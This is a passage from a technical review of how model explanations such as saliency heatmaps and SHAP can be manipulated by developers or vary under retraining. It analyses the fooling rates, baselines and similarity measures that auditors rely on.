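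Overall accuracy can also hide a loss in one class. After the search swapped VGG19's LRP heatmaps between fire trucks and one other class, Top-5 accuracy on fire trucks fell from 94% to 78%. Heo and colleagues consider the class accuracies similar to the originals, given that each class has only 50 validation images. Still, the altered network missed 11 of the 50 fire trucks, while the original missed 3.

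Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not prediction agreement, so readers can't tell how often the original and altered networks labeled an image differently. Such disagreements would not by themselves produce different heatmaps, because both heatmaps explain the image's correct class, whatever the networks predicted. A high fooling success rate (FSR) shows only that the heatmaps changed. Calling them "fooled" assumes that the network still relies on the same evidence, which Heo and colleagues checked separately with a deletion test on one altered network.

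### Noise, hardened networks and SmoothGrad

A regulator might expose altered weights by adding a little random noise to them, if the alteration were fragile. Heo and colleagues tried this on a ResNet50 that they had altered to move its LRP heatmaps to a fixed location. As the noise grew, the accuracy of the original and altered networks changed similarly, and the FSR did not change radically. They conclude that detecting or undoing the alteration would not be simple, although they tested only this one defence.

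Training a network to withstand adversarial images, which carry small perturbations designed to cause mistakes, didn't prevent the fooling either. When a ResNet50 trained this way was altered while that training continued, its Grad-CAM heatmaps moved to the target location. Its accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial images held steady.

SmoothGrad resisted fooling better because it averages over noisy copies of an image, which removes slopes that vary between nearby points. Heo and colleagues altered a VGG19 to move its plain-gradient heatmaps to a fixed location, then checked its SmoothGrad heatmaps. By the time those looked convincingly fooled, the network had lost about 10% in Top-5 accuracy, far more than in the other experiments. Heo and colleagues suggest that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool.

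This finding is based on one network, one kind of change and a visual judgement, without a fooling success rate. The search also targeted the plain gradient rather than SmoothGrad, so it tested transfer to SmoothGrad.

The results are different for language models. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a trained text classifier with a small second network that barely affected the predictions but dominated the gradients, so that the explanation would highlight the first word of the text, whatever it was. The table shows how often the first word got the highest score before and after they added the second network.

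| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

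SmoothGrad was fooled almost as often as the plain gradient on three tasks and more often on the fourth. The original and altered models differed in accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On the first two tasks, where Wang and colleagues also compared individual predictions, the models agreed on 99% and 98% of inputs. These models are much closer to equal than the ImageNet networks are.

SmoothGrad averages slopes over nearby points, which only helps if the misleading slopes vary between those points. In the loan example, the altered model has large weights on income and taxes, and its slopes are the same at every input, so SmoothGrad would return the same misleading scores as the plain gradient.

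Integrated Gradients mostly resisted fooling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to implementation invariance, since the two models' outputs were nearly equal. But its resistance depended heavily on the fooling method. When the researchers also trained the original sentiment model to have small gradients before combining the two networks, Integrated Gradients gave the first word the highest score in 47.8% of sentences, with accuracy at 92.4%, compared with the original 92.7%. On the sentence-pair task, the same step raised the figure to only 5.6%.

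Wang and colleagues report what is effectively a fooling success rate, with two improvements. They count how often the first word has the highest score, which requires no threshold set by eye. They also give figures for the original model, which show how often this happens without any attempt to fool the explanation.

### How much weight the rate can bear

Heo and colleagues set their thresholds by watching heatmaps change during the search and noting the score at which the fooling looked successful. This is a reasonable way to start, but other viewers might have chosen different thresholds, and the paper doesn't show how that would change the rates. In the invented example, moving the threshold by 0.05 raised the rate by 20 points. Publishing the distribution of scores would let readers apply their own thresholds. Anders and colleagues partly did this by plotting the median and quartiles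 of the similarity to the target image for both the original and the altered network.

Sampling error is minor. A 95% confidence interval extends at most 1 percentage point either way with 10,000 images and at most 7 with 200, but it only describes the particular altered network that was tested. Each rate comes from a single search, and another search with different random choices might have found a network with a quite different rate. So the 26.6% rate for LRP on DenseNet121 doesn't establish that LRP is harder to fool there than on VGG19, where the rate was 87.5%.

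A rate may be low because the explanation method resists manipulation, because the search was too weak to find a suitable model, or because the interval was too strict. Heo and colleagues suspect that a strict interval at least partly explains DenseNet121's near-zero swap rates, since some of its example heatmaps had visibly changed. They also suggest that the rates may be related to the network's complexity, but three architectures are too few to test that.

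Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, found a way to separate a weak search from a resistant model. They let every weight vary within a small range, say 2.5% either way, and calculated an interval that is certain to contain each pixel's slope for every combination of weights in that range. If no heatmap inside these intervals comes close enough to the target, no search within the range can succeed on that input, however clever it is. The share of inputs with such a proof is the certified robustness. For inputs that someone could fool by changing the weights within the range,

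$$\text{FSR of the search} \;\le\; \text{true share} \;\le\; 1-\text{certified robustness}$$

If a search fools 10% of inputs and the proof covers 70%, the true share that can be fooled is between 10% and 30%. If the proof covers none, the share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

The second situation arose with normally trained networks. One resisted the search very well on a set of chest X-rays, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify it. The failed search was therefore weak evidence that the network was safe. The network may still have been safe, because the calculated intervals are wider than the true ones and also include weights that would ruin the accuracy.

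Wicker and colleagues got useful certificates only by training networks to keep the intervals narrow, which lowered accuracy by about 3% on the X-rays and 5% on photographs of skin conditions. The certificates cover the input gradient and small changes to the weights, and they point out that a misleading model will always exist outside that range. For the handwritten digits, they again set the threshold by eye. For two financial datasets, they used a more meaningful test of whether the attack could push gender into the five highest-scored features.

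The most serious omission is a rate for ordinarily retrained models. The FSR for centre-of-mass changes is 81%, but the centre might also move by a tenth of the diagonal on many images between two ordinary training runs, since that distance is only about one cell of a coarse Grad-CAM grid. If the rate between ordinary runs were 5%, nearly all of the 81% would be due to the search. If it were 60%, a regulator who saw such a shift could conclude very little about the developer. The baseline for swapped classes is probably close to zero, because retraining is unlikely to make the elephant heatmap resemble the fire truck one.

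### What researchers have measured since

Later researchers have repeated and extended the 2019 experiments, mostly using other measures. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained four ImageNet networks further so that their heatmaps would highlight the border of the image. They rescaled each heatmap to between 0 and 1 and reported the mean squared error between heatmaps before and after the extra training, averaged over 5,000 images.

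The version of Grad-CAM being tested explains the difference between a class's logit and the average of all the other logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this difference, so it can't be used to manipulate the heatmap. On unaltered networks, this version's heatmaps were practically identical to Grad-CAM's.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
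|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Logit-difference version | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |

The new version changed much less on three of the networks and about equally on the fourth. Reporting an average error avoids arguments over thresholds, but a regulator can't tell from it whether a few heatmaps changed completely or all of them changed a little. Piland and colleagues give no ImageNet accuracies for the altered networks, so we don't know whether they are equally accurate. They don't include networks that had the same amount of extra training without the push towards the border, which would show how much of the error comes from further training alone. They also don't report a search that targeted the logit-difference version, which a developer would try once auditors had adopted it.

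Some recent papers report no comparable rate. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) applies passive fooling to two-class image problems and concludes from example heatmaps that most of the models were fooled, though a detector of fake irises resisted more than the others. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and shows that an attacker can steer its heatmaps towards a chosen target without changing its predictions.

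*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) instead tests whether an auditor could recognise a manipulated explanation. The experiment recreates an earlier attack that makes LIME and SHAP rate a discriminatory feature as unimportant, then scores the explanations with three quality measures that don't require knowing the correct one. One measure, AXE, rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones every time. This is more useful to a regulator than a count of changed heatmaps, although the test used tables of named features, not photographs.

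A developer may not need to alter a model, because he can train many in the ordinary way and submit the one with the most convenient explanation. *X Hacking* (2024) tests this with software that automatically trains and compares many kinds of model. Some of the resulting models reversed the direction of a feature's SHAP values and were also more accurate than the baseline. However, this search may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time.

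Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, propose a score for how much choice such a developer has. Let $s_f$ be the share of near-optimal models that rank feature $f$ among their $k$ most important. The score is

$$\mathrm{XHack} = 1 - \max_f s_f$$

If the feature that appears most often in the models' top $k$ does so in only 40% of them, XHack is 0.6. Unlike the FSR, XHack describes unaltered models, but it measures each feature's importance over a whole dataset rather than in a single explanation.

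A developer can still manipulate the story when XHack is 0, although Woźnica and colleagues say this is impossible. Suppose all ten near-optimal models have income in their top three features, but only five have race there. XHack is 0 because all ten share income, yet the developer can submit one of the five models in which race seems unimportant. An auditor concerned about a particular feature should look at $s_f$ for that feature, which is 50% for race in this example.

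They compared two automatic training packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. With a small tolerance, XHack was close to zero on most datasets for AutoGluon and markedly higher for H2O. It rose for both as the tolerance grew. They conclude that H2O's users are considerably more exposed to this kind of selection. However, they measured importance in AutoGluon's models by shuffling each feature and recording the effect on performance, and in H2O's neural networks by the sizes of the weights. Part of the disagreement among H2O's models may therefore come from comparing two explanation methods.

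## How much heatmaps change under ordinary retraining

To interpret Heo and colleagues' fooling rates, we need a baseline for how much heatmaps change when a team simply trains the same kind of model twice. Published measurements range from nearly identical heatmaps to hardly any agreement. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers retrained and how they compared the results.

### Initial weights, data order and dropout

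Besides the initial weights and the order of the examples, training often has a third source of randomness, dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. For each dataset, Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, 100 only in data order, 100 only in which neurons dropout switched off, and 100 in all three. They did this at each of four batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each weight update), for a total of 8,000 networks across five datasets.

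Three of the datasets were tables, with 617 sound measurements per spoken letter, 64 pixel values per handwritten digit and 21 measurements per artificial waveform. A small network with two hidden layers classified these, and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, classified the image collections FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The heatmaps came from the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, and top-k overlap was measured only where two networks gave an input the same label. None of the four methods draws random samples, so the differences come from the networks and not from rerunning the methods.

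On the tabular datasets, heatmaps were generally least similar between networks with different initial weights. Varying the initial weights, data order and dropout together gave much the same result as varying the initial weights alone, while varying only the data order or only the dropout left the heatmaps more alike. Accuracy also varied more when the initial weights differed. On the spoken letters, its standard deviation was 1.6 to 1.8 points between networks with different initial weights, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 points when only dropout varied. Fewer networks with different initial weights therefore came close to the best accuracy, but the heatmaps of those that did were less alike, so the number of near-optimal models is a poor guide to how much their explanations vary.

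On the images, the three sources of randomness differed less in their effect. Heatmap overlap there also changed little as the tolerance for equal accuracy went from 0.1 to 3 points, so a stricter tolerance would not have made the heatmaps agree.

Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic visual features in every run, and that chance agreement is more likely on CIFAR-10 because the top 10% of its values contains about 307 entries. But the number of entries doesn't affect the average chance overlap. They acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, because each type of data had its own type of network. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, also differed, at 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images. Small steps may keep a network close to its initial weights, which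 would make those weights matter more on the tables, but the experiment didn't test this.

The result on tabular data matters most to auditors. An auditor who retrains a model several times from the same initial weights, changing only the data order, will probably underestimate how much the model's explanations vary.

### Low consistency in networks, high consistency in support vector machines

Watson and colleagues found far less agreement. They retrained models after changing the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. Their consistency score is 1 if a linear classifier can only guess which model a heatmap came from and 0 if the classifier is always right. They used MNIST digits and 77,483 chest X-rays, in which the models had to detect edema, a build-up of fluid.

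| Model | Data | Method | Model's accuracy | Consistency | How often the classifier picks the right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | SHAP | 94.1% | 0.94 | 53% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | MNIST | SHAP | 99.1% | 0.22 | 89% |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | SHAP | 98.1% | 0.07 | 97% |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | SHAP | 99.4% | 0 | 100% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | SHAP | 75.7% | 0.33 | 83% |
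| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 75.7% | 0.17 | 92% |
| Three DenseNet-121s, voting | X-rays | SHAP | 80.8% | 0.34 | 83% |

Combining three networks made the predictions on X-rays more accurate but hardly changed the consistency of the explanations.

Watson and colleagues describe the classifier's score as its average training accuracy from tenfold cross-validation. If they scored it on heatmaps it had already seen, the classifier could have partly memorised noise, and the true consistency would be higher. The score also can't rank the sources of randomness well when it is close to zero. For the fully connected network, it was 0.066 when the seed varied and 0.062 when the data order varied, so these results do not contradict the larger effect of initial weights that Apicella and colleagues found.

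The support vector machine (SVM) looks like a striking exception. An SVM separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and training it means solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w^\top\phi(x_i)+b)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x_i)$ is a fixed transformation of training image $i$, $y_i$ is its label (1 or −1), and $C$ sets the penalty for errors. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the images, and the squared term makes the optimal $w$ unique. A solver that runs to convergence therefore returns practically the same SVM whatever the seed. If two models are the same, their explanations should be too, so a consistency of 0.94 would not show how SHAP behaves when SVMs differ.

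However, the SVMs can't all have been the same. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points when the seed varied and 0.8 when the data order varied, which should not happen if they all reached the optimum on the same images. Perhaps the solver stopped early, or each run used a different sample of the training data. The single optimum probably still explains much of the 0.94, but we can't say how much without knowing how different the SVMs were. The result supports Watson and colleagues' view that random training causes the inconsistency in neural networks, but it doesn't show that equally accurate SVMs in general have similar explanations, because another value of $C$ could give a different SVM with the same accuracy.

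### Networks whose heatmaps barely changed

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found much higher agreement between runs. Their models predicted how real 1,367 AI-generated pictures looked to people, on a scale from 0 to 100. They took six pretrained image networks and added to each a small network that turned its features into a rating. They trained this addition ten times per architecture, each time with a new seed and random split of the pictures.

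| Architecture | Correlation of Grad-CAM heatmaps | Intersection over union, top 5% | Correlation of LIME heatmaps | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (a ResNet trained without labels) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
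| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Similar predictions did not reliably mean similar heatmaps. DenseNet161's ratings varied less from run to run than those of the two VGG networks, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps varied far more.

The original networks were frozen, meaning their weights never changed, so the correlations of 0.99 don't show that training these architectures from scratch would give the same heatmaps. Every run has identical feature maps, and only the weights Grad-CAM uses to add them up can differ. If most of the maps are bright on the same face, the sum will also be bright there for almost any positive weights. Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that their figures describe the stability of the added part, not of the whole architecture.

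Changing the architecture had a much larger effect. To compare two architectures, they averaged the ten Grad-CAM heatmaps each one gave for a picture and correlated the averages. Agreement was low to moderate overall but strong for some pictures. With a method that covers small patches of the picture one after another, the average correlation was near zero for every pair except VGG16 and VGG19, which reached 0.35. This method was too slow to repeat across seeds, so they used one run per architecture. The near-zero correlations could therefore come partly from differences that also occur between runs of the same architecture.

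These architectures were not equally accurate either, with typical errors ranging from 7.1 to 9.9 points on the rating scale. The VGG networks also seemed to use different information. People's ratings of how real a picture looked were closely related to their ratings of its quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with the realism ratings (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four architectures. The VGG heatmaps differed from the rest, as would be expected if those networks were predicting quality rather than realism.

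*Instability and Interpretability Discrepancies Between CNNs and Vision Transformers in Keratoconus Detection* (2026) found intermediate agreement between seeds. The study used seven seeds each to train a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The task was to detect keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea, in a set of 4,011 maps of the eye's surface. The average SSIM between Grad-CAM heatmaps from different seeds was 0.456 for the convolutional network and 0.604 for the transformer.

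When the researchers removed the highlighted region, the convolutional network's confidence fell more than the transformer's. They conclude that the convolutional network's heatmaps were more faithful but less stable. The transformer's confidence could also have fallen less because it copes better with missing regions, whatever its heatmap highlights. One network of each kind on one task is too little to establish a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

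### Why the image studies seem to conflict

A consistency of 0 for ResNet18 and a correlation of 0.99 for ResNet152 could both be true of the same pair of networks, because Watson and colleagues' classifier needs only a small, regular difference to identify which model produced a heatmap, and a difference that small hardly affects a correlation. Calculating the correlation between their SHAP heatmaps would show how much of the gap between the two results comes from using different measures.

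Even within one study, how stable heatmaps appear depends on the similarity measure. In the image-realism experiment, heatmaps from different runs had a correlation of 0.99 but an intersection over union of 0.77 for the top 5% of pixels. That corresponds to a top-k overlap of about 0.87, so roughly one in eight of the most important pixels changed between runs. For DenseNet161, about four in ten changed.

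Coarser heatmaps also favour agreement in the image-realism study. SHAP gives an MNIST digit 784 scores, while Grad-CAM on ResNet152 computes only a 7 by 7 grid. Once enlarged, these grids correlate well even if the fine detail would have differed. LIME, which scored up to 150 segments per picture, had lower correlations than Grad-CAM in five of the six architectures, though its random sampling may account for some of this. The explanation method also mattered in the X-ray experiment, where consistency was half as high with Integrated Gradients as with SHAP.

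The task affects how similar unrelated heatmaps would be. Corneal maps all have the same round layout, so two heatmaps could reach a fairly high SSIM just because both are blank at the edges. Comparing heatmaps of different patients would make the keratoconus result easier to interpret.

I think the amount of retraining is the most important difference. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the features fixed and retrained only the last part of the model. The X-ray networks continued training from existing weights, and the networks in Apicella and colleagues' experiments started from random weights. A developer who updates only the final layers of a model can expect more stable Grad-CAM heatmaps than one who retrains it from scratch.

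### Changing the type of model

Developers working with tables often choose between entirely different types of model. Thackshanaramana B trained five models on each of 24 datasets. Four of them (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) combine many decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. The fifth, logistic regression, is a linear model. The study compared SHAP rankings only for inputs that all five models labeled the same way, on average 68.3% of the test inputs. Each of these inputs gave ten pairs of models to compare, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

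The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. Four of the ten model pairs combined a tree model with logistic regression, so the 35.4% rate would have been different with more linear models or none.

The explanations also disagreed about the most important features. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, though only 8.0% had none of the three in common. For criminal defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated as high-risk, XGBoost's explanations gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%), while those for logistic regression gave the most to age (42%).

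To show that randomness in training did not cause the disagreement between XGBoost and logistic regression, Thackshanaramana B trained XGBoost repeatedly with different seeds and compared the explanations. Their correlation was exactly 1.000, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression explanations averaged 0.369 on the same data. But the 1.000 has the same weakness as the SVM result. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, notes that boosted trees such as XGBoost's are deterministic unless each tree uses a random sample of the rows or columns, so without sampling a new seed returns the same model. With sampling, Bensmail's models did differ, but their SHAP explanations still had an average cosine similarity of 0.984, where 1 means identical up to scale. Boosted trees therefore seem stable under retraining, though not perfectly.

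Small neural networks were much less stable:

| Pair of models | Average Spearman correlation | Correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Retraining a neural network changed its explanations almost as much as replacing it with a different type of model. As Thackshanaramana B acknowledges, this result doesn't fit neatly with the paper's claim that the type of model determines the explanation.

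### Equal labels do not make equal functions

At least one of Thackshanaramana B's five models disagreed with the others on almost a third of the test inputs, so the models were not prediction-equivalent over the whole test set. Their average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost.

Two models can give the same label to every possible input and still have different correct heatmaps. Suppose one model's score is $x_1$ and another's is $x_1e^{x_2}$, and both approve an applicant if the score is positive. Since $e^{x_2}$ is always positive, the models approve the same people. But at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, the slopes of the score with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are (1, 0) for the first model and (1, 1) for the second. Heatmaps based on these slopes differ, and both are correct, because $x_2$ affects the second model's score even though it never changes the decision.

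Tree and linear models are likely to differ in this way. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, and with the standard assumption that absent features vary independently, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average. The other features don't appear in the formula. A tree model, by contrast, can learn that experience matters more for people with a degree, and its SHAP value for experience then depends on education. Thackshanaramana B argues that this gap between tree and linear models will remain however much data they have. That is plausible wherever such interactions exist, but it means that the models compute different functions, not that SHAP fails to describe them.

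Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. The study used an exact SHAP algorithm for the tree models and a sampling one for logistic regression. Sampling noise was small, but the two algorithms may also treat absent features differently, which would widen the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs. That gap was 0.261 with SHAP and 0.078 with LIME, so its size depends heavily on the explanation method. On a text dataset with 856 word counts, 61.4% of correlations were below 0.5, compared with 12.3% on a banknote dataset with four features. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to more interactions in the text data, but a rank correlation over 856 words mostly compares the order of words that hardly matter to either model.

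Disagreement also appears outside tabular data. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees and graph neural networks to predict actions in real driving scenes, represented as graphs of objects and relations. They found significant disagreement in feature importance both within and between the two types of model. They suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem, but they tested only two types of model, and a third might give consistent explanations.

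### One cluster of explanations or several

If the explanations of retrained models formed a few clusters, an auditor could describe each one and report how often it occurs. Bensmail developed the EvoXplain procedure to look for such clusters, and in 2025 described distinct "basins" of explanations. In the October 2026 version, Bensmail no longer claims a particular number of clusters for the main example, because the explanations there change gradually.

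That example uses the activity of 1,000 genes to tell tumours from normal tissue. Bensmail split the patients at random 100 times and trained 100 logistic regression models on each split, for 10,000 in total. Within a split, each model had a different regularisation strength, which sets how heavily large weights are penalised. Like the SVM, this kind of model has a single optimum for each setting, so models from the same split differ only because their settings do. Each explanation is a model's SHAP or LIME scores averaged over 200 patients near the decision boundary, and the averaging may hide larger differences for individual patients.

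Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models, but in none for weakly regularised models. A unique optimum makes the explanation reproducible at one regularisation strength, but another strength with nearly the same accuracy can produce a different explanation.

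Bensmail looked for clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into $k$ groups around $k$ centres. With LIME, it found two clusters in all 100 splits. With SHAP, it found two in 19 splits, three in 56, and four or more in 25. K-means can divide any continuous range into groups, just as it could divide people into "short" and "tall" even if there were no gap in their heights. The explanations shifted steadily as the regularisation changed, so the number of clusters depended on the explanation method and not only on the models.

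Other kinds of variation produced different patterns:

| Models | What varied | Pattern of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Regularisation strength | A gradual change |
| Deep network | Random seed | One main group, with a few reversed explanations under SHAP |
| Boosted trees with random sampling | Random seed | One tight group |
| Reconstruction of a published cancer study | Patients used for training | Almost no agreement |

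In 79 of the 100 splits, k-means separated two to seven of the 100 deep networks from the rest. These networks were about as accurate as the others, but their SHAP scores mostly had the opposite sign. The average cosine similarity between SHAP explanations was still 0.857, which alone would suggest a single group. An average hides such a minority, so an auditor should also look at the least similar pairs.

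The reversal may come from softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. Bensmail used SHAP to explain the logit for one class and LIME to explain the probability, and the reversal did not appear with LIME. These networks might be a measured example of what Lerma and Lucas warned could happen in ordinary training, but Bensmail didn't confirm this by explaining the difference between the logits.

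The reconstructed cancer study shows the least agreement. Its model predicts resistance to radiation from 22,835 genes in 915 tumour samples. Bensmail trained the model on 20 random selections of patients, and any two of the resulting models shared only about nine of their top 50 genes, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Agreement was about as low when both models were explained on the same 40 patients, but explaining one model on two separate groups of 40 gave nearly the same genes. So the differences came from the models, not from the patients used for the explanations.

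The 20 models were not equally accurate, however. Their AUROC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The experiment still shows why an average explanation can mislead. When Bensmail averaged the 20 explanations and took the top 50 genes, the closest single model had only 23 of them in its own top 50.

### Language models

Most of these measurements come from tabular and image data. For text, Apicella and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bogaert and colleagues, which found that language models with similar performance but different training settings can have substantially different explanations for the same text. A comparison of language models also has to measure how much explanations vary between reruns. This variation was considerable when Müller and colleagues applied SHAP to news texts.

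*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to make explanations from different training runs easier to compare. Every model uses the same library of concepts, and its explanation divides the output among those concepts, relative to a fixed baseline. Two explanations therefore can't differ merely because they use different concepts or baselines. But each run still learns its own weights, so two equally accurate models could give the same concept very different scores. The paper cites earlier work for its claim that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations. Showing that the shared library reduces this problem would require training the same language model several times and comparing the concept scores for the same texts.

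## Unreliable explanation or changed reasoning

When two equally accurate models receive different heatmaps, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation method is unreliable. The argument has three premises:

1. The two models behave the same.
2. The method gives them different heatmaps.
3. A method that reports what a model relies on gives the same heatmap to models that behave the same.

If all three premises are true, the method does not show what a model relies on. But premise 3 is false for the kinds of sameness an auditor can check.

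### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose every fire engine in a photo collection is red and has a ladder, and no other vehicle has either feature. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a red vehicle and $x_2$ be 1 for a vehicle with a ladder. Model A scores a photograph as $f = x_1$ and model B as $f = x_2$. Both give the same score to every photograph in the collection. The input gradient is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Occlusion shows the same difference, since covering a fire engine's ladder leaves A's score at 1 but lowers B's to 0.

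These heatmaps should differ because the models behave differently. If a town paints its fire engines white, model A will miss them and model B won't. A method that gave both models the scores (0.5, 0.5) would be more stable, but it would describe both models incorrectly.

One way to repair premise 3 is to require that the two models give equal outputs on every possible input. Under implementation invariance, their heatmaps must then be identical, but no test set can establish premise 1 for real networks. Another way is to require that the models rely on the same evidence. This makes premise 3 true almost by definition, but an auditor then needs a way to find out what the models rely on without trusting the heatmaps being tested.

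### Holding the predictions fixed

Premise 1 fails for any image that the two models label differently, so the auditor should keep only the images that both models label the same way and report how many remain.

The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* applies this rule to changes in the image. It compares a model's heatmaps for an original and an altered photograph only if the predicted class is the same, and it reports the share of pairs kept. Without this filter, up to 99% of the pairs involved a changed prediction, so a heatmap that seemed unstable could have correctly reflected the new prediction. When two models are compared on the same image, the share of pairs kept is the rate at which their predictions agree. For the retrained ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared, it would be about 84%.

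The share of images kept can also reveal a problem with the experiment. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* kept 58.8% of images after a 15-degree rotation but fewer than 0.1% after a 20-pixel shift. This is hard to believe, because the rotation moves pixels near the corners by about 40 pixels. The paper also reports that its smallest set of kept pairs contained 553, but 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet photographs is 40. The filter is sound, but the stability scores for shifted images deserve little weight.

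Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, used a stricter filter on chest X-rays. They compared three networks before and after fine-tuning, and kept an image only if all three classified it correctly both times. This left 2,430 of 3,354 images (72.5%). Using the same images for every network makes the comparison fairer, but one weak network can shrink the set for all of them. Requiring correct answers also removes images on which both models make the same mistake, which an auditor may particularly want to examine.

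The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* mentions another stricter rule, which would also exclude pairs whose confidence changes by more than a set amount, but does not test its effect. Whichever rule the auditor chooses, the images kept are likely to be easier, and the heatmaps may differ more on the excluded ones.

### Do the heatmaps really differ?

Premise 2 depends on the explanation method and on the measure of similarity. Elangovan and Ting tested two methods related to Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map separately, and Grad-CAM++, which gives each map one weight, as Grad-CAM does, but calculates it differently. The table shows how similar each network's heatmaps were before and after fine-tuning. To calculate intersection over union, they rescaled each heatmap to between 0 and 1 and marked every pixel above 0.2.

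| Network | LayerCAM, intersection over union | Grad-CAM++, intersection over union | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by intersection over union, InceptionV3 has the most stable heatmaps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most stable heatmaps with Grad-CAM++. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the score was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody can call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method.

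In their results, the choice of measure matters even more. By correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods, but it comes last by intersection over union. Intersection over union also depends on how much of the image the marked areas cover. Two unrelated areas that each cover seven eighths of an image score about 0.78. A low score from one method and one measure is therefore weak support for premise 2.

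### Blaming the method and blaming the models

The best argument against the methods doesn't depend on premise 3. In the loan example from Anders and colleagues, changing an applicant's gender reverses the decision in both the original and the altered model. Yet gender almost disappears from the altered model's gradient heatmap, so an auditor who took that heatmap as evidence of fairness would be wrong. Anders and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these methods as proof that an algorithm decides fairly.

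Heo and colleagues make a similar case for image classifiers. They argue that explanation methods should have to be checked for resistance to deliberate changes in the model, alongside the existing sanity checks.

Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistent explanations to the models. They applied SHAP to different kinds of model, and its explanations were far more consistent for support vector machines than for neural networks. If SHAP itself were erratic, they could expect inconsistent explanations for both. They suspect that each retrained network picks up different accidental patterns in the data. As an example, they cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token in the X-rays. The token showed which hospital an image came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.

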